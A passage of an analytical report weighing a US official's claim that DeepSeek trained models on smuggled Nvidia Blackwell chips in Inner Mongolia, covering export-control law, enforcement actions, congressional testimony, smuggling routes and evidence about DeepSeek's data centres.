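The clearest public account of American methods is the joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the Departments of Commerce and Justice on their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company they suspect of violating export controls. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for possible diversion of sensitive chips. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month, agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that enforces export controls, visited the company with Singaporean law enforcement officials. The agents interviewed the chief executive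 and carried out an end-use check, an inspection to establish whether goods are where the buyer said they would be and are used for the stated purpose. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

No agency has publicly tied any of these methods to the claim about DeepSeek's Blackwells. Some would not have worked, because American agents cannot inspect a data centre in Inner Mongolia without Chinese permission and cannot compel DeepSeek's staff to talk. The agents could still ask Nvidia and the makers of its servers for sales records, question middlemen outside China and look for buyers whose orders made no sense for their business. Those methods are better for finding missing chips than for learning which model somebody trained on them. If Washington really knew about the training, it probably had another kind of source.

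Prosecutions have not supplied the missing details. The two departments counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but their statement does not mention DeepSeek. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro Computer with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China, according to an article on the website of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Cases on that scale make it more plausible that Blackwell chips could reach a Chinese AI company, but they do not establish that any reached DeepSeek.

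DeepSeek itself appears not to have been charged or penalized over Blackwells by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence against the accusation, because DeepSeek's managers are in China, where the US cannot arrest them, and prosecutors have more to gain from pursuing sellers and middlemen within their reach. An investigation might also be under way in secret, as the Megaspeed inquiry was for much of its duration.

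### The blacklisting that stalled

In June 2026, Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported, citing Reuters, that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, well before the February interview. The committee also approved the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. American suppliers need a licence, which is hard to get, to sell to a company on this trade blacklist. Companies are normally listed after the committee approves them, but the administration held off because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing.

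The End-User Review Committee decides on additions to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) describes its members as representatives of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote, so an approval does not mean every department agreed.

The committee made its decision before the official spoke to Reuters in February, so it was not reacting to the Blackwell story, and it may have acted mainly on other grounds. Stan connects the case against DeepSeek with the State Department official's claim that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations, and does not report any committee finding about Blackwells. It would therefore be wrong to treat the approval as a second confirmation of the chip claim.

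When the official declined in the February interview to discuss whether DeepSeek might buy H200s, a government committee had already voted to put the company on a blacklist. Whatever the government believed about the Blackwells, it chose not to list DeepSeek. Listing the company would have made little difference to direct sales of Blackwells, which the US already barred from China, but it would have made H200s much harder to buy. It would also have affected renting, because companies on a US trade blacklist were not free to use restricted chips remotely, as Reuters explained in June 2025.

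That choice is poor evidence of what Washington knew, because the reported reason for it was diplomatic. A government can believe an accusation and still decide that acting on it would do too much harm.

In November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the list, but not DeepSeek. Listing intermediaries in Southeast Asia presumably does less harm to US relations with Beijing than listing one of China's best-known AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny, the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion for those seven and did not state that any had taken place. Adding DeepSeek on similar grounds would therefore not prove that it had Blackwells.

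### On the record about distillation, silent on the chips

Three security agencies publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation in September, but no US official appears to have repeated the Blackwell claim on the record.

The kind of evidence available may explain the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic had already described suspicious activity on their own services, so officials could discuss distillation without exposing a secret source. They could not do the same with the chip claim if it came from an informant or an intercepted message. They may also have been reluctant to draw attention to a failure of their own export controls. Diplomacy alone cannot explain the difference, because a government afraid to offend Beijing with a public accusation would not have published the September advisory.

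But the government might also have stayed silent because the February official overstated the evidence, or because it later came to doubt that evidence. Nobody in the administration seems to have withdrawn the claim, though the official was unnamed, so no one has an obvious duty to correct it.

### What Congress heard in December 2026

Two congressional sessions in the first week of December came closest to the subject. Both centred on Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

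House lawmakers questioned Huang under oath behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists among the interview's highlights that he did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train AI models on Blackwells. That question is close to the February accusation but not the same, because DeepSeek could have trained a model on smuggled Blackwells without Nvidia's help, and Nvidia's engineers could have helped a Chinese customer that was renting Blackwells abroad.

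Huang's answer reveals little in either case. The two chairmen counted 122 uses of "I don't know" and 138 of "I do not recall" in the transcript, so one more does not suggest that he was hiding something about this subject. The list also comes from two politicians who were pressing Congress to pass new export controls before the end of the year. Huang was clearer about policy, testifying that selling Blackwells to China would be good for America, which angered lawmakers, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang left many questions unanswered when lawmakers queried Nvidia CEO* (2026).

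Huang did change his position on smuggling in general. In 2025, while Nvidia was seeking licences to sell to China, he told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons. After the closed session, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

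Huang's admission removes an objection to the February accusation, since Nvidia no longer disputes that people smuggle its chips into China. The weight of a complete system was never a strong argument, because smugglers can ship servers separately. But Huang was talking about Nvidia chips in general. He did not identify DeepSeek as a buyer or establish that the smuggled computers contained Blackwells.

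The senators did not start from a government finding about DeepSeek either. In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, spoke of "troubling reports" that advanced American chips were reaching Chinese-owned companies, and of Chinese developers using such chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He did not name DeepSeek in that statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

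The Commerce Department's records might be more useful than Huang's memory. Scott has ordered the department to preserve its files on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and has asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since the start of 2025. Commerce uses these letters to formally tell a seller that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. According to Gioino, Nvidia maintains that it never received one about Megaspeed, although the department had been investigating that company since 2024. The list could show whether Commerce warned a seller about DeepSeek or one of its suppliers. Lutnick, whose department did not answer Reuters in February, faces a subpoena if he does not appear before the committee voluntarily on 17 December.

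## How could DeepSeek have got Blackwells, and would that break US law?

The official said only that DeepSeek's possession of Blackwells "could" represent a violation, and was right to be cautious. US export law controls how people move powerful chips around the world and bars anyone from buying or using a chip they know was moved unlawfully, but it does not simply forbid a Chinese company to own one. Whether there was a violation therefore depends on how the chips reached DeepSeek, which the official declined to explain, and on what DeepSeek knew.

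### Which chips needed a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the controls in the Export Administration Regulations. AI chips above a certain level of computing performance fall under category 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Each category has an "a" group for the most powerful items and a "b" group for somewhat weaker ones.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) drew the present line between the groups. Each chip gets a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

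TPP = trillions of operations a second × length in bits of the numbers used

A chip belongs to the "a" group if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has enough performance per square millimetre. Only speeds on dense calculations count, and if a chip handles numbers of several bit lengths, its highest score applies.

NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) gives a dense speed of 36 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second for a server with eight B200s, or 4,500 trillion for each chip. Multiplying 4,500 by the bit length of 8 gives a score of 36,000, which is 7.5 times the threshold. The B200 gets the same score for 16-bit operations (2,250 trillion a second) and 4-bit operations (9,000 trillion), because its speed doubles each time the bit length halves. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on computing hardware, also lists a configuration that reaches 5,000 trillion 8-bit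 operations a second, which would score 40,000.

Each chip model has its own score, so Nvidia could in principle make a Blackwell weak enough to sell in China without a licence. The data-centre versions that the official presumably meant are far too powerful to qualify.

The H200, at 15,840, is also far over the threshold. Sending it to China still requires a licence, but the January 2026 rule made one easier to get. According to eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the easier review applies only to chips that score below 21,000, so the B200 exceeds both that limit and the one on memory bandwidth.

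The easier treatment of H200s was also limited to exports from the United States, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An application to send an H200 to China from Malaysia, or to transfer one between companies inside China, still faced a presumption of denial.

### Which places and companies the rule covered

China belongs to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. A seller needed a licence to send an "a" group chip to any of those countries. It also needed a licence to supply a company anywhere else if that company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in one of them. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, so on this reading a seller would also have needed a licence to supply a DeepSeek subsidiary in Singapore.

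In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send Blackwells to any country. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the new requirements, but it left the text in place. When the official spoke to Reuters, the published regulation still required a licence to ship Blackwells to France or Malaysia, but sellers were shipping them without one because the government had told them they could. This mismatch later caused confusion about Chinese subsidiaries.

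Nvidia has its chips made largely in Taiwan, but BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability* extends US export controls to certain foreign-made goods that are the "direct product" of American technology or software. A Blackwell that goes from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre and then to China can therefore come under American law without entering the United States.

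### Who can be liable

The most obvious offender is whoever ships a chip without the required licence. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that liability for this is strict, so BIS can act against a seller who did not know that the buyer had a Chinese parent company. Criminal punishment is harder to obtain because prosecutors have to show that the violation was wilful.

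General Prohibition Ten covers people further down the chain. It forbids anyone to "order, buy, remove, conceal, store, use" or otherwise deal in a controlled item knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. No licence exception applies. BIS's separate list of violations applies the same ban to any "person" and also forbids conspiring to break the rules. BIS's *§ 764.7 Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, which deals with goods sent to Libya, restates the ban and explicitly includes a "non-U.S. Third Party".

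Under the US government's interpretation of its law, DeepSeek would have broken it by buying Blackwells, storing them or training a model on them while knowing that someone had brought them into China without a licence. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from a deliberate effort not to find out. A Chinese AI company with a large number of B200s would struggle to claim that it didn't know about the ban. It would have a better excuse if it had only rented time on someone else's servers, since it might not know how the owner got the chips.

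US law can apply to a company in Hangzhou because jurisdiction in these cases depends on the chip rather than the buyer's nationality. Enforcing the law there is harder, because the US has no extradition treaty with China and prosecutors would have to wait for someone from DeepSeek to travel. BIS can act without a trial. It can add a company to the Entity List, a step a committee had already approved for DeepSeek. It can also issue a denial order, which bars a named company from transactions in goods under US control, and General Prohibition Four makes it unlawful for others to take part in what the order forbids. Both penalties do less harm to a company that already gets its best chips from smugglers than to one that still hopes to buy American goods lawfully.

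There were three main ways for DeepSeek to train on Blackwells, and the law treated them differently as 2026 went on:

| Transaction | 23 February 2026 | From 31 May 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping B200s into mainland China | Licence needed, normally refused | The same | The same |
| Selling B200s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence needed according to BIS, but sellers could not be sure that it was enforcing this | BIS confirms that it is enforcing the requirement | The same |
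| Renting out B200s in Malaysia to a Chinese company | Generally treated as lawful | The same | Licence needed above a set amount of computing |

### Smuggling by way of a data centre abroad

The Information's report of 10 December 2025, based on six unnamed sources, is the most detailed public account of how DeepSeek might have obtained Blackwells. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* puts the number of chips at "several thousand".

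The method relied on sellers being able to ship Blackwells to Southeast Asia. A shell company would buy servers for a data centre there and set it up exactly as the paperwork described. Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the equipment, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, and the server makers checked that everything was in place. After the inspectors left, dealers took the servers apart, brought them through customs under false pretences and reassembled them in China.

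The three summaries differ on some details. Bloomberg mentions only "unspecified countries", while the other two name Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware says the servers crossed the border in suitcases, but a complete eight-chip server weighs well over 100 kilograms, so suitcases could only have held parts. None of the three mentions Inner Mongolia.

The smugglers and their customers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers such as the HGX B200 to the GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips in a single rack. The smaller servers are easier to move and maintain, which makes them a sensible choice for a smuggler. This reported preference can be compared with the chip types that Will DePue later read from V4's weights.

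The reported quantity is also roughly what DeepSeek would have needed to train V4-Pro. Around 900 B200s could have pre-trained V3 in the time DeepSeek took, and V4-Pro is larger. Smuggling four thousand chips would mean moving 500 eight-chip servers, a large operation but a possible one if the dealers spread it over many shipments.

DeepSeek had reasons to want the chips. In its paper on V3.2, a model released in December 2025, the company said it would close a gap with the best American models by "scaling up the pre-training compute". Tom's Hardware cites reports from August that Huawei's Ascend servers had failed to train R2, the expected successor to R1, and that DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia hardware. The Decoder adds that Blackwells have circuits that speed up sparse attention, a technique in which the model consults only the most relevant parts of a long text. But a company that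 needs more computing power can rent it, buy more Ascends or wait for H200s, which Trump had agreed to allow two days before The Information published its story.

The account is plausible and detailed, but it rests on six people whom no outsider can question. The summaries do not make clear how many of the six had seen Blackwells at DeepSeek, rather than just knowing how the smuggling trade generally worked. The difference matters because someone in the trade could describe the dismantled data centres accurately and still be wrong about the final customer.

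### What Nvidia called "far-fetched"

Nvidia's best-known comment on the matter was a response to The Information's report in December 2025. The company told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no substantiation of, and received no tips about, "phantom datacenters" built to deceive it and its partners and then moved elsewhere. It added, "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive." Nvidia declined to comment when Reuters asked about the official's accusation in February, so an article that sets the "far-fetched" remark against the official's claim is quoting a reply to an earlier allegation.

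Nvidia also expressed doubt about only one method of smuggling and did not address whether DeepSeek had Blackwells. Its lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the reported method was meant to pass inspections, which show only that the servers are in the building on the day of the visit. Nvidia seems to have seen this weakness, since The Decoder cites a Reuters report that the company was developing a feature to track its Blackwells' location.

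### Who would have broken the law by smuggling

If The Information's account is right, somebody broke US law, though the first sale may have been legal. If a seller shipped B200s to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent and did not know of any plan to send them elsewhere, the sale was lawful under BIS's enforcement of the rules at the time. If the buyer was a shell company owned by a Chinese firm, the sale needed a licence.

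Moving the servers from Southeast Asia to China is the clear violation. It is a reexport of "a" group items to a D:5 country without a licence, and BIS would almost certainly have refused to grant one. Anyone who knowingly financed, carried or stored the servers afterwards would come under General Prohibition Ten, and so would DeepSeek if it knew where they had come from. If a dealer passed the servers to DeepSeek inside China, that would be an in-country transfer, which needs its own licence.

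If a server maker inspects a data centre that somebody later takes apart, the inspection does not make the company liable unless it had reason to expect the dismantling.

### How much smuggling is there?

Prosecutors have alleged large-scale attempts to divert Nvidia's chips. The charges they have brought under the Trump administration involve semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice. That total is the value of the goods in the charges, which are allegations, and doesn't measure what Chinese AI companies ended up using.

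The best-known case, involving the Singapore company Megaspeed, is still under criminal investigation. Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. Nvidia put it on its "no sell" list in June 2025. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Singapore confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. The two US departments promised to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but announced no charges.

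The case also shows why the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of smuggling. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If diplomacy affects which cases the government brings, some large cases may never reach court.

Supply-chain data suggest that many more restricted chips reached China than the prosecutions indicate. *No Red Flags*, an article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity ended up in China. An eight-chip B200 server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, according to the datasheet, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 105,000 of them, containing some 840,000 chips. This is only a rough guide, because the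 real mix presumably includes many Hoppers and part of the power may go to cooling. DeepSeek's reported several thousand chips would be less than 1% of that 840,000.

Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of the gap arises because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it first ships them. A server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia is therefore an import from Taiwan in China's figures but not an export to China in Taiwan's. Nanos and colleagues also report that servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, which is far too much for ordinary servers and about right for AI ones. They value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026, and $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000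 each.

The price argument is persuasive, though the paper acknowledges that the customs category also includes ordinary, unrestricted servers. I am more cautious about its claim that the United States is the largest source of chips re-exported to China.

Some of that flow could be lawful, because H200s licensed for China had to pass through an American testing laboratory first. The figures are also limited evidence about V4, because the average price rose sharply in 2026 and DeepSeek probably started pre-training V4 in 2025.

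These figures make it easier to believe that a company with DeepSeek's money and contacts could have obtained a few thousand Blackwells, even if the SemiAnalysis estimate were ten times too high. None of the figures identifies DeepSeek as a buyer.

### Buying through an overseas subsidiary

A Chinese company could also have a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia buy Blackwells openly. In June 2026, American officials were worried that Chinese companies had done this legally. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives Alibaba as an example of a company that could have done so.

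The gap arose by accident. In November 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement, for "a" group chips, into its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably ask whether the older requirement still applied.

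On 31 May 2026, BIS explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the license requirement still applied because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the promise not to enforce covered only chips that were not for Chinese-headquartered companies. People sometimes call this the June guidance because news coverage ran into June.

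Sources disagree on whether the guidance closed a loophole or restated existing law. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirements had "been in place since 2023". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, blamed the bureau's decision not to enforce some of its controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China*. The same article includes a claim that Chinese companies acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through such subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes an "ambiguity" that the guidance resolved.

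BIS has the stronger argument about the text, since the regulation never stopped requiring a licence for these sales. But McGuire has a strong point about what happened in practice. A seller who shipped B200s to a Chinese subsidiary in late 2025 could cite a public announcement that the government was not enforcing the provision that contained the requirement. BIS might still seek a civil penalty, because civil liability is strict, but it would be much harder to prove to a jury that the seller wilfully broke the law.

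BIS also said that, "until further notice", the guidance does not require bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise follow the regulations to stop using, storing or servicing their existing chips. Hogan Lovells reads this as a sign that such operators would not violate General Prohibition Ten.

The official spoke in February 2026, in the middle of this confused year, so a careful lawyer in the administration might well have advised saying "could". But the gap would not excuse the arrangement the official described, because it covered only chips that Chinese companies bought and kept outside China. Under everyone's reading of the rules, moving the chips to Inner Mongolia required a licence. A smuggling operation could therefore have begun with a subsidiary buying the chips in an arguably lawful sale, but shipping them to China without a licence would have been plainly unlawful.

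There is little evidence that DeepSeek bought chips through a subsidiary buying in its own name. The closest is a State Department official's allegation in June 2025 that the company had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia, but a shell company set up to hide its owner is different from such a subsidiary.

### Renting Blackwells outside China

DeepSeek could have trained a model on Blackwells without owning any. Its engineers in Hangzhou could have sent their code and data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, run the training there and downloaded the finished weights, without the chips leaving Malaysia.

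In February 2026, renting chips remotely was generally treated as lawful because the export controls applied to moving chips, and renting didn't move them. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not stop China from using American technology "through the cloud", according to ABC News. He had introduced a bill to cover remote access, which passed the House. The bill suggests that renting was not already clearly illegal.

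Renting out chips could still break US law. General Prohibition Seven bars Americans from providing services they know will support military intelligence in China, wherever the chips are. A data centre that bought chips specifically for a Chinese customer might also have needed a licence, because the requirement covers chips "for" Chinese-headquartered companies, and "for" could be read to include customers as well as buyers.

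BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, now requires a supplier to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it later starts to provide that much computing to such companies. Centres that were doing so before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

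The threshold is an aggregate score of 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Each B200 scores 36,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 333 chips, or 42 eight-chip servers. That many chips would take nearly five months to repeat V3's pre-training at the same efficiency. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips to train a model of V3's size slowly, but a larger model would take much longer. The company could not easily avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites, because data centres that share their workloads over a network count as one.

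The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US. This makes the smuggling method The Information described harder too, because a new shell company in Malaysia can no longer buy B200s without a licence application. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

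V4 came out almost seven months before the rule, so the new licence requirement does not determine whether any earlier rental was lawful. But BIS also made claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable". If BIS acted on them, a court might have to decide whether renting was ever as legally safe as the industry assumed.

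### Why the location matters

The official said the Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia, and much of the legal accusation depends on that location. If data-centre Blackwells were there in February 2026, somebody had almost certainly broken US law to get them there, since BIS refused licences by default and the official said the US was not shipping Blackwells to China. It would then be unclear mainly who broke the law and whether DeepSeek knew.

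If the chips were in Malaysia, DeepSeek could have trained its model on Blackwells, as the official claimed, without any of them entering China and perhaps without anyone breaking the law. An informant at DeepSeek might know that colleagues were using B200s but not where the machines were, because engineers use the same commands wherever the cluster is. The location was also one of the claims that the official hedged with "likely". If the official was wrong about it, the claim about training could still be right, but most of the case that DeepSeek or its suppliers had violated the export controls would be gone.

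## Does DeepSeek run a chip cluster in Inner Mongolia?

DeepSeek was recruiting data-centre staff in Inner Mongolia by April 2026 and reportedly plans a very large site there. But no public evidence establishes that it had any machines in the region on 23 February, when the official told Reuters that the Blackwells were "likely clustered" at its data centre there. Much of the case that anyone broke US law depends on the chips being in Inner Mongolia.

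### Why Chinese companies build there

Inner Mongolia is a Chinese region on the border with Mongolia, larger than France and Spain combined. Most of the news about DeepSeek there concerns the city of Ulanqab. In *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, Xu (2026) calls it an insignificant town by Chinese standards, with 1.7 million people on a vast grassland. But Apple, Huawei and Alibaba had made large investments there before DeepSeek, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch*.

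Electricity is a large part of the region's attraction. Ma, in *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure*, attributes the low prices there to abundant renewable energy. Data centres also need less electricity because the climate lets operators cool servers with outside air for much of the year. Ulanqab's average annual temperature is about 4.3 °C, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*, which an AI agent helped to write.

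Ulanqab is also only about 350 kilometres from Beijing. A signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a message can reach Beijing and return in around four milliseconds. Few users would notice that delay, and it hardly affects training, because most of the data moves between chips in the same building. An industry source told Ma that companies often train models in remote areas with cheap land and power, and run inference closer to their customers.

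China's "East Data, West Computing" programme is also moving energy-hungry computing away from the crowded coast. According to The Energy Mag, the national planning commission has made Inner Mongolia one of the programme's hubs and wants data centres there to have a power usage effectiveness below 1.2. This is the electricity a whole site uses divided by the electricity its computers use, so 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20%. *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab that August with a planned capacity of two gigawatts.

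All this makes Inner Mongolia a sensible place for DeepSeek to train a model. But someone who knew nothing about DeepSeek's chips could have guessed the region for the same reasons, so naming it adds only modestly to the official's credibility.

The official named no city in what Reuters published, and may not have meant Ulanqab. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, describes a large Huawei site in Hohhot, the regional capital. If DeepSeek had a cluster in Hohhot, the official would have been right regardless of the news from Ulanqab.

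### From job advertisements to a one-gigawatt plan

The first public sign of DeepSeek in Ulanqab came in April, about seven weeks after the interview, when the company advertised several senior jobs there at up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month. CnTechPost described the work as managing a data centre project from its start through construction to operation, and concluded that DeepSeek was planning to build one. The Energy Mag mentioned two posts, a data-centre engineer and a delivery manager, and listed maintaining AI server clusters among the duties.

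A delivery manager brings an unfinished site into service, so that job is evidence of a plan. The maintenance work suggests that servers already existed, but companies also hire people before the machines arrive. Neither account of the advertisements mentions a type of chip or a date when the servers started running, so the engineer might have been hired for a cluster in place since 2025 or for one due in the summer.

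The timing makes the official's claim slightly more credible. Kevin Xu, who had written about DeepSeek's data centres before, had assumed until then that they were mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing. The official had named Inner Mongolia while at least one informed observer thought they were elsewhere, which suggests that the US government knew something real about DeepSeek's infrastructure. But it may have known only about the plans. A company that intends to build in Ulanqab has to talk to the city government, power suppliers and contractors, and any of them could have been the source without ever seeing a Blackwell. Xu took no position on whether DeepSeek had smuggled Blackwells there.

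In June, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, a survey of six companies for Epoch AI, found a DeepSeek vacancy in data-centre operations based in Inner Mongolia. They took it as a sign that Chinese start-ups were building data centres as well as renting computing from companies such as Alibaba. The vacancy may have been one of those from April, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. It does show that DeepSeek wanted someone to operate a data centre in the region, but again not whether the machines had been there in February.

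Wu and colleagues also guessed, from all the job advertisements, that Chinese companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. If so, a cluster that DeepSeek used to pre-train V4 probably contained Nvidia chips, wherever it was. They found nothing about renting chips abroad, but companies would be unlikely to discuss that in job advertisements.

At the end of July, Bloomberg reported a much bigger project, citing people familiar with it. According to a summary of that report in *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026), DeepSeek intended to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Ulanqab and open part of it by the end of 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek itself had not announced the project.

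This site cannot have held Blackwells in February 2026, because its first part is not due to open until almost two years later. If DeepSeek had a data centre in the region when the official spoke, it was a different and probably much smaller one. The plan makes DeepSeek's interest in Ulanqab more certain, but it does not confirm that the cluster the official described existed.

In August, DeepSeek published its own recruitment notice for electrical and civil engineers, heating and ventilation specialists, and others to work on large-scale construction, with jobs in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab. According to the Chinese technology site TechNode, the work ranged from planning to operations, and from rooms that use megawatts to campuses that use gigawatts. Because the notice came from DeepSeek itself, it is better evidence than a report from unnamed people, but it is mainly evidence of future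 construction. The operations work could involve existing machines, but these could be in any of the three cities.

The new campus will apparently use Chinese chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cited a Bloomberg report that the site would run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which DeepSeek had not confirmed. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) gives the number as at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. A company can train one model on Nvidia chips and order Huawei's for later ones, so the plan is not evidence against the official's allegation. It does give DeepSeek an innocent reason to be in Inner Mongolia.

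### What Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors

In late July, a transcript of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread across the Chinese internet. It contains the most revealing statements about DeepSeek's chips, but nobody has authenticated it. The meeting seems to have taken place in May, since Liang mentions a model release in late April and expects the next one in late June.

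In *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, an article for the financial news outlet Yicai, Zhang reported on minutes of the meeting and noted that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed them. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript either, Fan and Li (2026) wrote in its article *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. But they also reported that DeepSeek suspended its next fundraising round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. That makes it likely that the meeting happened and that the leak resembled what was said there. It doesn't confirm any particular sentence, and the circulating text has garbled passages that look like transcription software errors.

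In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek has computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation (H-series) chips, most of which arrived in the previous month or two. He expects more large deliveries over the next few months, almost all from Nvidia, and wants to buy as many chips as he can at a reasonable price.

The word "equivalent" suggests a mixed fleet, since a company with only Hoppers could just count them. The other chips could be Blackwells, Ascends or both. Liang refers to Blackwell models several times, mostly to compare them with Huawei's products, and remarks that B200s would be good value in any quantity a buyer could find, but he never says that DeepSeek owns any. The transcript contains no mention of Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia or any other place where DeepSeek keeps its machines, so it is not evidence for or against the official's claim about location.

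Liang came closest to an admission when he said that China's big internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", as translated in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. He did not explain which rules he meant. He could have meant smuggled Blackwells, or H200s bought without Beijing's approval, since China was restricting imports of those. Even if he meant smuggled Blackwells, he was describing what DeepSeek could buy in May, several months after it would have begun training V4.

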